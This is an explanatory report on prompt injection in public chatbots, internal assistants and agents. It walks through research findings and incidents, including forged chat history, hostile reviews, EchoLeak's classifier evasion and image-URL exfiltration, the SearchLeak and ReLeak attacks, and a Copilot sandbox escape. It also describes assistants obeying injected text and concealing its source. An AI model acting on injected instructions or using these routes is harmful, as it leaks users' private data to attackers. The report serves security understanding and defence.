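# Prompt injection in public chatbots, internal assistants, helpdesk agents and agents with write access

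## What prompt injection is and what makes a deployment exposed

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and most other current assistants. An outsider gets text into the model's input, and the model follows it as if the software's owner had written it. The damage ranges from a silly answer to a stolen account or a deleted database, and depends mostly on what the owner has connected the model to.

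The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted several examples of odd behaviour by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and the software developer Simon Willison (2022) argued in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* that they amounted to a security flaw. In the simplest example, the prompt began with an instruction to translate a text from English to French, but the text contained an instruction to ignore those directions and answer "Haha pwned!!", which GPT-3 did. This harmed nobody, but developers were already building products the same way, by adding a customer's words to the end of a prewritten instruction. Wikipedia credits Jonathan Cefalu of the firm Preamble with reporting the flaw to OpenAI earlier, in May 2022, as "command injection". Goodside's example is a direct prompt injection, in which the person talking to the system types the hostile instructions.

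Five months later, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that the attacker can be someone other than the person typing. In what they called indirect prompt injection, the attacker's instructions are in content that the system reads for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a support ticket. David C gives a harmless example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter's software asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements, and a candidate with no access to the software has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Greshake and colleagues found the same weakness in a real product, the Bing Chat sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where text on a web page that the user could not see could steer the chatbot.

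### One sequence of text

Both attacks work because a language model takes in everything it has to work with as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model produces the most likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, usually come first, followed by the user's message. In a system with retrieval, the surrounding software also fetches documents or emails and adds them to the sequence so that the model can answer from them. Many systems also let the model make tool calls, which are requests for other software to do something, such as search a mailbox or change a booking. The results of those calls are added to the sequence too.

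*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how developers usually label a model's input. A template puts a special marker before each stretch of text, showing whether it comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool. Nothing else in the model's architecture separates the stretches. Model makers then train their models to rank text by its label, giving the system prompt priority over the user and treating tool output as information rather than commands.

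SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, and it has been solved. An attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a name, and the database runs it. The fix is to send the application's command and the user's input through separate slots, so the database can never run the input as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current designs. David C agrees, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate slots for instructions and data. Training and labelling are attempts to add a distinction between the two that isn't built into the technology.

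*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that the style of a text had far more effect than its official label on whether the models tested internally represented it as coming from a user or a tool. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity while it processed ordinary web text. The same passages appeared under every label, so the probes could learn only how the label itself changed the model's internal state. The researchers then took 200 real chatbot conversations and put the users' words under the tool label, which is where a hostile instruction in a web page would sit. If the label determined how the models represented the text, the probes should have stopped identifying those words as a user's. Across four models, the probes still gave a probability of 76–88% that the text came from the user, and never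 more than 20% that it came from a tool.

The probe readings also correlated with the agent's behaviour. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send a private file to an outsider, keeping the command fixed and varying the text around it. The success rate rose from 2% when the command registered least as user text to 70% when it registered most.

Ye and colleagues probed only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and left larger ones to future work. In a related test, they found that plain injections succeeded only 0–2% of the time on every model but one. They attribute that resistance to training on familiar attacks, which would explain why unfamiliar ones get through. This explanation is plausible, but the probes don't test it directly.

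### Jailbreaking is a different attack

Jailbreaking means getting around the safeguards that a model's maker has built into the model, for example to obtain instructions for making a drug. People often call this prompt injection, which Willison (2024) objected to in a post titled "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins a developer's trusted text with somebody else's untrusted text. Jailbreaking doesn't require an application. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions.

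The term "prompt injection" is still used inconsistently. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard references, the OWASP list of top risks for language-model software and the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both classify jailbreaking as prompt injection. The techniques overlap, but the distinction matters for anyone who runs an assistant, because most injected actions are acceptable in themselves. Forwarding an email, for example, breaks no safety rule and does harm only when the wrong person asked for it. A model that reliably refuses to explain drug synthesis may therefore still forward the email.

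### Four kinds of deployment

A public chatbot answers visitors on a website, usually from the company's own product pages. Anyone can type to it, often without logging in.

An internal assistant answers employees' questions using their documents, mail and calendars. Outsiders cannot use its chat window, but they can send an employee an email that the assistant later reads.

A helpdesk agent can reset a password or change a contact address. The people who write to it have often lost access to their accounts, so they cannot log in to prove who they are.

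An agent with write access can create, change or delete things, whether those are files, program code or customer records.

The categories overlap. A shop's chatbot becomes an agent with write access when the shop lets it cancel orders, even if the product keeps its name. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre identifies tool access as the important step, which turns bad text into exposed data or unauthorised actions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) goes further and claims that every design decision that makes an agent more capable than a chatbot gives attackers more to work with. "Every" is probably too strong, but the claim seems right for mailboxes, memories and payment tools.

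### The confused deputy

Long before language models, programmers used the term "confused deputy" for software that misuses its owner's authority on a stranger's behalf. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could use Tymshare's compiler, a program that turns code into something the machine can run, and could name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for the notes. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

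The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but the customer did not. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and permits its use. The customer supplies a key with the request, so a customer who has no key to the billing file cannot have the compiler write to it.

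An assistant that reads a stranger's email while holding an employee's permissions has the same problem as the compiler. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that they are a harder case than classical deputies, which programmers can repair. Programmers could specify in the compiler's code whose authority each write should use. A language model generates a request to forward a file from a single sequence that mixes text from different sources, with no dependable record of whose words produced the request. He therefore advises limiting the possible damage and keeping language models out of jobs that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

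### Injection and missing permission checks

Some incidents that look like prompt injection are partly or wholly caused by an older, simpler fault, a missing permission check. Suppose a web shop displays an order at an address ending in 1001, and a customer who changes the ending to 1002 sees a stranger's order. The shop's code never checked whether the customer had a right to see it. This differs from the confused deputy at Tymshare, where the system did check permission and the check passed because the compiler had it.

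Language-model systems can have the same fault as the shop. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, makes this comparison for retrieval without access control, which can return documents that the person asking has no right to see. An ordinary question is enough to retrieve them, without any hostile instruction.

One way to tell whether an attack exploits a missing permission check or the model's own permissions is to send the same request directly to the underlying software from the attacker's account. If the request succeeds, the check is missing and the attack didn't need the model. If the software refuses the request but accepts it from the model, the attacker is using the model's permissions.

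One system can also have both faults. For example, a password-reset tool might accept calls only from a helpdesk agent and reset whichever account the agent names. An attacker cannot call the tool directly, but can try to fool the agent, which is the deputy, into calling it. The tool also never checks that the person asking owns the account, and the only safeguard is a line in the system prompt telling the model to verify identity. Better training might make the model harder to fool. A deterministic check could refuse the reset even if the model had been fooled, because it is a rule in ordinary code outside the model that no wording in the conversation can change.

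### Four questions for any deployment

1. Who can get text in front of the model? Dehghantanha separates the outsider who writes to the system from the content provider, who controls something the system will read and may never use the system at all. Greshake and colleagues list several ways in: a web page that turns up in a search, an email sent straight to the target, or a snippet that a user copies from the attacker's site and pastes into the chat. A login page keeps strangers out of the chat window and does nothing about the other routes.

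2. Whose authority does the model act with? It may be nobody's in particular, as with a chatbot that can only quote public pages. It may be that of the employee who asked the question, or of a service account with rights over every customer. The wider the gap between that authority and the attacker's own, the more an injection gains.

3. What can the model read or change, and can anyone undo the change? David C suggests assuming the worst, namely whatever would happen if the attacker had direct use of the same tools. Reversal deserves its own look. Staff can restore a deleted record from a backup if a backup exists, and they can reverse a password reset, though not what the intruder read in the meantime. Nobody can unsend an email.

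4. By what route can data leave? Security people call the removal of private data to a place the attacker can read exfiltration. When the attacker is the one chatting, the model's reply is already a way out. In an indirect attack the reply goes to the victim, so the attacker needs something more, such as a tool that sends mail or a web request that carries the data in its address. Without such a route an injection can still falsify an answer or delete a file, which is why published rules on combining permissions, such as Meta's "Rule of Two", count the power to change things alongside the power to send things out.

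### Three meanings of "exposed"

People who call a deployment exposed may mean that attackers can easily reach it, that the model is likely to obey them, or that obeying them would do serious harm. A deployment can have one of these properties without the others. A public chatbot without tools is very easy to reach, but a successful attack on it may only embarrass its operator. An agent that can delete a company's database but reads only files written by its owner is hard to reach, though a successful attack on it would be ruinous.

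Expected loss is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed and the cost of each success. To use invented figures, a chatbot that receives 10,000 hostile messages a year, obeys a fifth of them and loses $1 each time has an expected loss of $2,000. An agent that faces ten attempts, obeys one in fifty and loses $100,000 each time has an expected loss of $20,000, despite far fewer attacks and a much more resistant model.

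The multiplication understates the risk to a well-defended system, because attackers pick their targets and try again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from failure. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, reports that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against injection and jailbreaking, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

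## Public chatbots: a study of seventeen website plugins

A shop or a town council can add a chatbot to its website by installing a plugin, without writing any code. The plugin adds a chat window to the page, combines each visitor's question with the owner's instructions and product information, and sends the combined text to a commercial model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 of these plugins and the websites that use them.

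The researchers, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, found the websites through Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. Each plugin leaves a recognisable marker in a page's code. They searched the August 2024 archive for these markers and found 10,417 sites. By April 2025 the number had grown to 17,474. The sites included those of local governments, universities, charities and international airports, but fewer than one in ten ranked among the million most popular on the web.

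The researchers visited 200 of the sites with a marker and got answers from a chatbot on 125. Another 37 displayed a chatbot that didn't respond, often because the owner's OpenAI quota had run out. If that sample is representative, about 6,500 of the 10,417 sites had a working chatbot.

Kaya and colleagues left out enterprise platforms such as Zendesk, Intercom and Tidio, which they considered less prone to the faults they were looking for. Their results therefore apply mainly to small organisations and don't show whether the expensive platforms are safer.

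### Forged conversation history

Most of the plugins sent each message to the server as a separate web request, and the server didn't automatically remember earlier ones, so the plugin had to store the conversation somewhere. Eight of the seventeen stored it in the visitor's browser, which sent the history back with every new message. The server then passed this history to the model without checking that it was genuine.

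Visitors can change anything their own browsers send. On these sites, a visitor with some technical knowledge could insert a fake chatbot reply that appeared to accept a new role. Seven of the eight plugins also accepted forged system messages, which labelled the visitor's words as the developer's and gave them the corresponding priority. About 8,000 sites had one of the eight plugins, none of which showed the forgeries in the owner's dashboard.

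Kaya and colleagues tested the fault on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin by trying to make each chatbot reveal its system prompt. Asking for the prompt directly worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged chatbot reply on 55%. Together, the methods extracted a prompt from 73% of the sites.

The researchers had no original prompts to compare the extracted ones with, and a model can make up a plausible system prompt. Most were probably real, though, because 76% closely matched known templates. The matches also suggest that the prompts contained few secrets. Site owners had mostly added a name for the chatbot, a tone of voice or the company's contact details.

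### Customer reviews in the chatbot's input

Fifteen of the plugins can collect text from the owner's website for the chatbot to use in its answers. This saves the owner from typing in every product description, but they collect all the visible text on a page, including customer reviews. Anyone who can post a review can therefore attempt an indirect injection. A hostile review can affect every later customer who asks about the product, whereas a forged conversation affects only the attacker's own chat.

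Seven plugins put the collected text under the system label instead of the tool label, which gave a stranger's review the same standing as the owner's instructions.

To find out how many chatbots already received text written by outsiders, the researchers chose 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Thirty-six of the shops displayed reviews on their product pages. Without posting anything themselves, the researchers asked those shops' chatbots about particular customers' complaints, and thirteen answered with details from the reviews.

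Kaya and colleagues report this as about 13% of e-commerce websites. That is a broad claim for a sample of 100 shops on a single plugin. Sampling error alone would allow a true figure between roughly 8% and 21%. The test could also have missed some exposed shops, since several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. The 13% refers to shops whose chatbots received outsiders' text, and nobody tested whether a hostile review would have worked on those chatbots.

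### What the attacks achieved

For the controlled tests, the researchers built their own version of a plugin and set it up as a sales assistant for Nalgene water bottles, using 35 pages from the company's shop. They ran it with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all from 2024 or 2025. Newer models may give different results.

The researchers wrote three system prompts, modelled on ones they had found on live sites. The loose prompt told the chatbot to act as a sales agent but set no firm limits on unrelated work. The hardened prompt told it to refuse anything outside its role. The strict prompt added an explicit ban on programming.

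The attacks had three goals. In task hijacking, the attacker tried to get the chatbot to do free work, in this case writing a short computer program. In system prompt extraction, the attacker tried to obtain the owner's instructions to the chatbot. In tool hijacking, the attacker tried to make the chatbot post a malicious link to a company-wide channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, using a tool that normally posted a notice to a different staff channel whenever a visitor mentioned certain topics.

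The table gives the attack success rates that Kaya and colleagues measured, averaged across the models.

| Goal | System prompt | Ordinary visitor message | Forged chatbot reply | Forged system message (OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task hijacking | Loose | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| Task hijacking | Hardened | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| Task hijacking | Strict | 0% | 15% | 24% |
| System prompt extraction | Loose | 28% | 41% | 54% |
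| System prompt extraction | Hardened | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| System prompt extraction | Strict | 1% | 42% | 60% |
| Tool hijacking | Loose | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| Tool hijacking | Hardened | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| Tool hijacking | Strict | 37% | 71% | 60% |

Each model made ten attempts per combination. The last column covers only the five OpenAI models, because the others don't accept extra system messages during a conversation. Its figures aren't directly comparable with the rest of the table.

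Kaya and colleagues say that forging the history made unwanted behaviour three to eight times as likely. That understates the problem for task hijacking under the hardened prompt, where ordinary messages never worked and forged ones worked in 38–62% of attempts. Part of the gap may come from the test design, because the ordinary visitor had to put the hostile instructions and the request into one message, while the forger could send them separately. The tests therefore don't isolate the effect of the label. Ye and colleagues found that a text's label affected how models internally represented it less than its style did.

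Stricter prompts helped against task hijacking. With forged system messages, the attack success rate fell from 98% under the loose prompt to 24% under the strict one. Writing a computer program is unrelated to selling water bottles, so a rule against unrelated work covers it, and a ban on programming covers it more directly.

The same rules did little against tool hijacking, because posting a notice is part of the chatbot's job and the attacker only changes where the notice goes and what it contains. The plugin also keeps its instructions for using the tool in a separate block of text, which the researchers did not change when they hardened the rest of the prompt.

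For ordinary messages, the average of 37–38% combines very different results across models. All three Gemini models and Claude 3.5 Haiku posted the malicious link in every attempt, whichever prompt they had. OpenAI's five models did so twice in 150 attempts. Choosing the right model would have given a site owner far more protection against this attack than rewriting the system prompt. However, no provider was the safest against every attack, since Anthropic's models resisted the other two better than OpenAI's did.

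With forged chatbot replies, the success rate of tool hijacking rose from 48% to 71% as the prompt became stricter. Almost all of the increase came from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The effect may be specific to those models with these prompts, so it is weak evidence that stricter prompts generally make tools less safe.

Kaya and colleagues then added rules to the tool's instructions, including one to use only the channel and topics that the owner had listed. This reduced attack success rates by 40–75%, a good result for a few lines of text. But a model can still ignore the rules, and the conference reviewers noted that it remains unclear how well they work against adaptive attacks. A deterministic check would be more reliable. If the plugin's code fixed the channel and rejected any topic not on the owner's list, the attacker's link could not reach the rest of the company even if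 the model tried to send it.

The researchers also tested a hostile review by having an innocent customer ask about a bottle. The review contained instructions for the chatbot to search the web for a competing brand and show the customer the links. The attack worked in 6–13% of attempts when the plugin labelled the retrieved text as tool output, and in 28–41% when it added the text to the end of the system prompt. Under the loose prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the review in one of ten attempts with the tool label and nine of ten when the text was in the system prompt. Some smaller models followed the review less often than Sonnet 4 when it was in the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models are better at following any instructions they find there.

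### Which plugins were fixed

The forged-history fault has a conventional fix. The server can either keep its own copy of the conversation or attach a digital signature to each genuine message and reject any message without one.

Kaya and colleagues reported the fault to all eight developers in October 2024. By December, the developer of the most popular plugin had moved the conversation to its server and introduced stricter prompt templates that forbid programming. The developer of the most popular plugin for WordPress, a widely used system for building websites, acknowledged the fault but said that some workflows rely on changing messages. That plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts the message. The other six developers hadn't fixed the fault by the time of the paper. In April 2025, about 5,700 sites used one of the seven unfixed plugins.

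The researchers also told the developers of the two most popular plugins about the danger from reviews, but neither took steps to reduce it. The researchers' remedy is a program that finds the parts of a page written by visitors so that the owner can exclude them. On ten real shops, it found the right sections with one false alarm and cost about five cents a page.

### The one-dollar car

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a ChatGPT-powered chatbot on its website. According to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), software engineer Chris White was looking at cars there and asked the chatbot to write a computer program, which it did. His screenshots spread online, and other people began testing the chatbot. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to accept an offer of one dollar for a Chevrolet Tahoe, whose list price was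 $58,195 according to VentureBeat.

The deal was not legally binding. Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, shut it down on the dealership's site. The damage seems to have been limited to embarrassment and the cost of answering many strange questions.

Fullpath gave a more flattering account in a statement to The Autopian for *There Were More Than 3,000+ Attempts To Hack Dealership’s AI Chatbot*. The company counted over 3,000 attempts in one weekend and claimed that its chatbot had thwarted all of them, which the screenshots appear to contradict. Business Insider saw some of the logs and confirmed that the chatbot often refused silly requests. Fullpath also claimed that the chatbot never disclosed confidential dealership data. That may well be true, but it's unclear whether the chatbot had any to disclose.

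A chatbot's offer can cost a company money if the company decides to honour it. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) describes a chatbot at BMW Toronto that offered a customer $27,162.79 for his used car because it confused his loan balance with the purchase price. The dealership withdrew the offer, then reinstated it after the broadcaster CBC contacted the dealership. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, but someone who manipulated one into making a believable offer might have a better chance of getting paid than someone who asked for a new car for a dollar.

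### Eurostar and the argument about severity

The train operator Eurostar's chatbot had a version of the forged-history fault, so the fault isn't confined to small websites. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes a test by Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners. Eurostar's server received the whole conversation with each message but checked the signature only on the latest one. Donald could therefore change the earlier messages and send a harmless final one. This got him past the content filter, and he extracted the system prompt and the name of the underlying model. He also made the chatbot return web code that ran in his own chat window.

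Eurostar fixed the faults. A spokesperson told City AM (*Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*) that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that customer data was behind a login. Donald agreed that the injection hadn't exposed other users' data, but said the risk would be greater if Eurostar later connected the chatbot to customer accounts.

mldangelo, a developer who works on the security-testing tool Promptfoo, argued that most of this didn't deserve to be called a vulnerability. Getting past the filter on a public help chatbot only lets someone steer what the model writes, and a system prompt is not much of a secret when Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. In his view, a serious finding would need to involve another customer's data, an unauthorised action such as a refund, or code that runs in someone else's browser.

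He is right about the harm that Donald demonstrated. But the absence of worse findings is only modestly reassuring, because the permitted scope of the test excluded trying to reach other customers' conversations. Eurostar's server also accepted made-up conversation numbers, which could have let an attacker place code in another customer's chat, though Donald didn't try this.

### Lenovo's Lena

Four months before the Eurostar report, researchers at the news site Cybernews described an attack on Lena, the computer maker Lenovo's GPT-4-powered customer service chatbot. The attack could run code in someone else's browser. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) explains it in detail.

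The researchers sent Lena a single message of about 400 characters. It began with an ordinary product question, then directed the chatbot to write its answer in HTML, the code that browsers turn into web pages. The answer contained a hidden instruction for any browser displaying it to send its session cookies to the researchers' server. A session cookie is a small piece of data that keeps a user logged in, and someone who steals one can often enter the account without a password.

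Lenovo's server saved the answer in the conversation history with the code still in it. An attacker could then ask to speak to a person. When a support agent opened the conversation, the agent's browser would run the code and send the agent's cookies to the attacker.

Cybernews concluded that an attacker could use those cookies to log in to Lenovo's support system as the agent and potentially read other customers' conversations. Its researchers also thought an attacker might be able to install a backdoor or reach other computers on the network, but they didn't attempt either, so this is speculation. The theft of session cookies is much better supported and is serious on its own.

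Lenovo confirmed that the chatbot had a cross-site scripting vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider's code run in another person's browser. It said it had fixed the problem and that the researchers' disclosure had allowed it to do so "without putting our customers at risk". CPO Magazine's *Researchers Able to Abuse Lenovo’s “People-Pleasing” AI Chatbot* says it's unclear whether criminals had used the flaw before then.

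The attacker only needed Lena to write code that the support agent's browser would run, because the browser already had the staff permissions that Lena lacked. Lenovo could have prevented this with ordinary web security, by removing code from Lena's answers or displaying them as plain text. The model would still have been open to prompt injection, but the support agent would have seen odd-looking text instead of having their login stolen. Customer messages can also reach AI agents that work for support staff, and removing web code doesn't protect those agents from hostile instructions in plain language.

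### Customer records and tools

Anyone can attack a public chatbot, as often as the site allows. If the chatbot has access only to public product pages, an attacker may get it to write computer programs at the owner's expense, or to say something that embarrasses the owner when a screenshot is shared.

A public chatbot can leak private information as soon as its owner adds it. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that revealed email addresses and past customer service conversations. They attribute these leaks to the way sites customise chatbots with their own data. The problem is a missing permission check, so preventing injection wouldn't solve it.

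Tools let chatbots take actions. The most popular plugin in the study introduced them in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots that used them, equivalent to about 2% of the plugin's sites. Most of these tools seem fairly harmless. Of the 144 chatbots, 43 could search the web, 40 could show a booking calendar and 10 could send Slack notices.

Another 42 had tools that the site owners had built. Leaked descriptions suggest that some of these custom tools could look up orders, query databases or help recover passwords. A website chatbot that can change a customer's account carries the risks of a helpdesk agent. Kaya and colleagues didn't try to hijack the custom tools, because testing them on live sites could have triggered real actions.

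## Internal assistants: data leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Teams, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. Employees use it to summarise their mail, draft documents and find things in their company's files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of one attack on Copilot, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted the assistant by mid-2024.

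Outsiders can get text into Copilot indirectly, by emailing an employee whose mail it reads, sharing a document, or sending a link that opens Copilot with a question already filled in. When Copilot searches for an answer, it uses the employee's permissions, which may cover a mailbox, a calendar and thousands of shared files. Like Hardy's compiler, it can be tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them.

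Attackers usually get the data out by exploiting how browsers load images. A browser requests an image by sending the image's address to a server, which logs the address. If the address contains a password, the server's owner has the password, even if no image exists.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, built a working attack on Copilot and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May. The attack became public on 11 June under the name EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the standard public catalogue of security flaws. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Fortune (2025) that reverse engineering Copilot took his team about three months.

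Reddy and Gujral reconstructed the attack from public reports. They didn't reproduce it and had no access to Microsoft's filters, so they had to infer some details. In their account, the attack had five stages.

Microsoft had a classifier, a program trained to detect indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection attacks. The classifier would have caught an email that openly told Copilot to ignore its instructions. Aim's researchers got past it by wording their email as an ordinary business request to the human recipient.

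**A normal request retrieves the email.** The email did nothing until the employee used Copilot, perhaps to summarise recent mail or find information about a project. Copilot's retrieval system then fetched the email along with internal documents and put everything into the same input. Microsoft had no barrier at this stage between text from outside the employee's company and text from inside it. Reddy and Gujral classify this as a failure of least privilege, the principle of giving a system only the permissions its task requires.

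Copilot followed the instructions in the email and picked out the most sensitive information in its input. It also followed an instruction not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer pointed the employee to the source. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), Aim's own report, calls this an "LLM Scope Violation".

Copilot wrote the private data into a link to the attacker's server. Microsoft had a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link, and Aim used a less common one. At this point the attack would have worked if the employee had clicked the link.

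**An automatic fetch sends the data out.** To avoid needing a click, the researchers had Copilot include an image in its output instead, because the chat window loads images automatically. Microsoft's content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load content, blocked images from the attacker's server. However, the list included a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any web address it receives. The browser sent this service an address on the attacker's server that contained the stolen data, and the server received the data when Teams fetched the address.

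EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning the employee didn't have to open the email or approve anything. It worked only if the employee asked a question that made Copilot retrieve the email.

The content security policy is a deterministic check, but it failed because Microsoft's list of trusted services included one that would fetch content from any address. Enforcing a rule outside the model protects it from prompt injection, but the rule can still fail if it is written incorrectly.

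### Was EchoLeak the first of its kind?

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in real use. Willison, linking to Ravia's report, however, described it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He also considered it another example of what he calls the lethal trifecta: a system that combines private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

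Willison seems closer to the truth about the basic method. EchoLeak was new mainly because it needed no click from the user and got past several defences in a widely used business product. "Weaponized" is also a strong word for a researchers' demonstration. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a customer.

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft later began stripping the less common links and embedded images from outside content, and added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. They also propose marking outside text with tags and telling the model never to follow commands inside them. They call this a hard separation, but it isn't one. Probes by Ye and colleagues suggest that such labels affect a model less than the style of the text does, and EchoLeak's email was written like a legitimate request.

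Another of their proposals is more convincing. When an employee asks about an internal project, the retrieval system could leave out mail from unknown outside senders unless the employee asks to include it. Ordinary code can enforce this rule before any mail reaches the model. But Copilot would sometimes miss a relevant message from a customer or supplier, and outside mail is a large part of what office workers want help with.

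Their paper has a table of which defences would stop each stage of the attack. The accompanying text describes the ticks as results from "our tests", but elsewhere they say that they ran no experiments, so the table is best read as their judgement.

### SearchLeak and attacks through links

An attacker can also put the instructions in a link. In January 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real website, and Copilot followed the instructions in the link's address. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that the safeguards against leaks applied only to the first request, so the researchers bypassed them by having Copilot repeat its actions. Copilot then took further instructions from the attacker's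 server, even after the victim had closed the chat.

Microsoft fixed Reprompt, and the article reported that business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot weren't affected. Five months later, Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which used the same kind of link against the business product. Taler (2026) writes in *SearchLeak* that the researchers were surprised that the technique worked there, because business products are supposed to have extra safeguards.

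The attack began when an employee clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address, which ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to block. Copilot's search page treated the text in the address as a request and ran it without further action from the employee. Copilot then searched the employee's mail and wrote what it found into the address of an image.

Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web code in Copilot's answer into plain text so that the browser wouldn't load the image. But it took effect only once the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers as it writes them, so the browser had already requested the image by then.

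The content security policy should still have stopped the request from reaching the attacker, but it allowed requests to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which can look up an image from its web address. The browser sent the attacker's address to Bing, and Bing's servers fetched it. This kind of flaw and the timing problem are both more than a decade old, Taler notes, but the injection gave an outsider a way to reach them.

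SearchLeak has features of both direct and indirect injection. An outsider wrote the instructions, but they reached Copilot as if the employee had typed them. Training a model to distrust text in emails and documents doesn't protect against an instruction that arrives in the user's own search box. A conventional remedy would be to fill in the box but not run the query until the employee presses a button, although some employees would still press it.

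In the published demonstration, Copilot leaked the subject line of one email. That can be serious because services often put sign-in codes in subject lines, and an attacker who already has someone's password may need only the code. Taler also lists salary information, acquisition plans and meeting notes among the data at risk. That is a reasonable inference from what Copilot could search, but the demonstration did not show them leaking.

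The consumer version of Copilot was also vulnerable through links. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes one such flaw, CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301). Varonis's researchers found it by questioning Copilot about its refusals until its answers led them to a link that ran automatically. When a user asked Copilot to summarize a web page, a companion flaw let the page plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they remained even if the user changed their password.

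### ReLeak's three ways out

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacks came from the team behind EchoLeak, which had become Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. This time the researchers used AI agents to generate and test hostile prompts.

The ReLeak attacks differed in how they got the data out, but each began as EchoLeak had, with an email that Copilot read while answering an ordinary request, and Microsoft's classifier failed again. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot didn't carry out direct orders from the email but could be made to follow instructions that looked like legitimate requests.

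One attack used an image, much as EchoLeak and SearchLeak had. Copilot put confidential information into the image's address, and Bing fetched the image from the attacker's server.

Another used Copilot's ability to create files for an employee. The researchers had it create one containing a web address with confidential data in the address itself. Once the file was in OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's online storage services, Microsoft's background software opened the address and sent the data out. This could happen after the chat had ended. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the method worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Restrictions on what the employee's browser may load couldn't stop it, because the request came from Microsoft's servers.

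The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter. Copilot can write and run short programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from everything else. According to Punto Informatico, Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. The researchers found ways past the block and had a Python program send the data directly to an outside server.

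An attacker needed only one of these routes. Cato's researchers said attackers could also combine the routes in a larger attack, but they didn't demonstrate that.

Document creation and code execution each gave attackers another way to send data out. Copilot Cowork, a more independent version of the assistant, had a similar problem. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, explains that Cowork could email the user's own inbox without asking for approval. These emails could contain external images that loaded when the user opened the message, and loading them could send data out. That data could include download links to the user's files that worked without a login.

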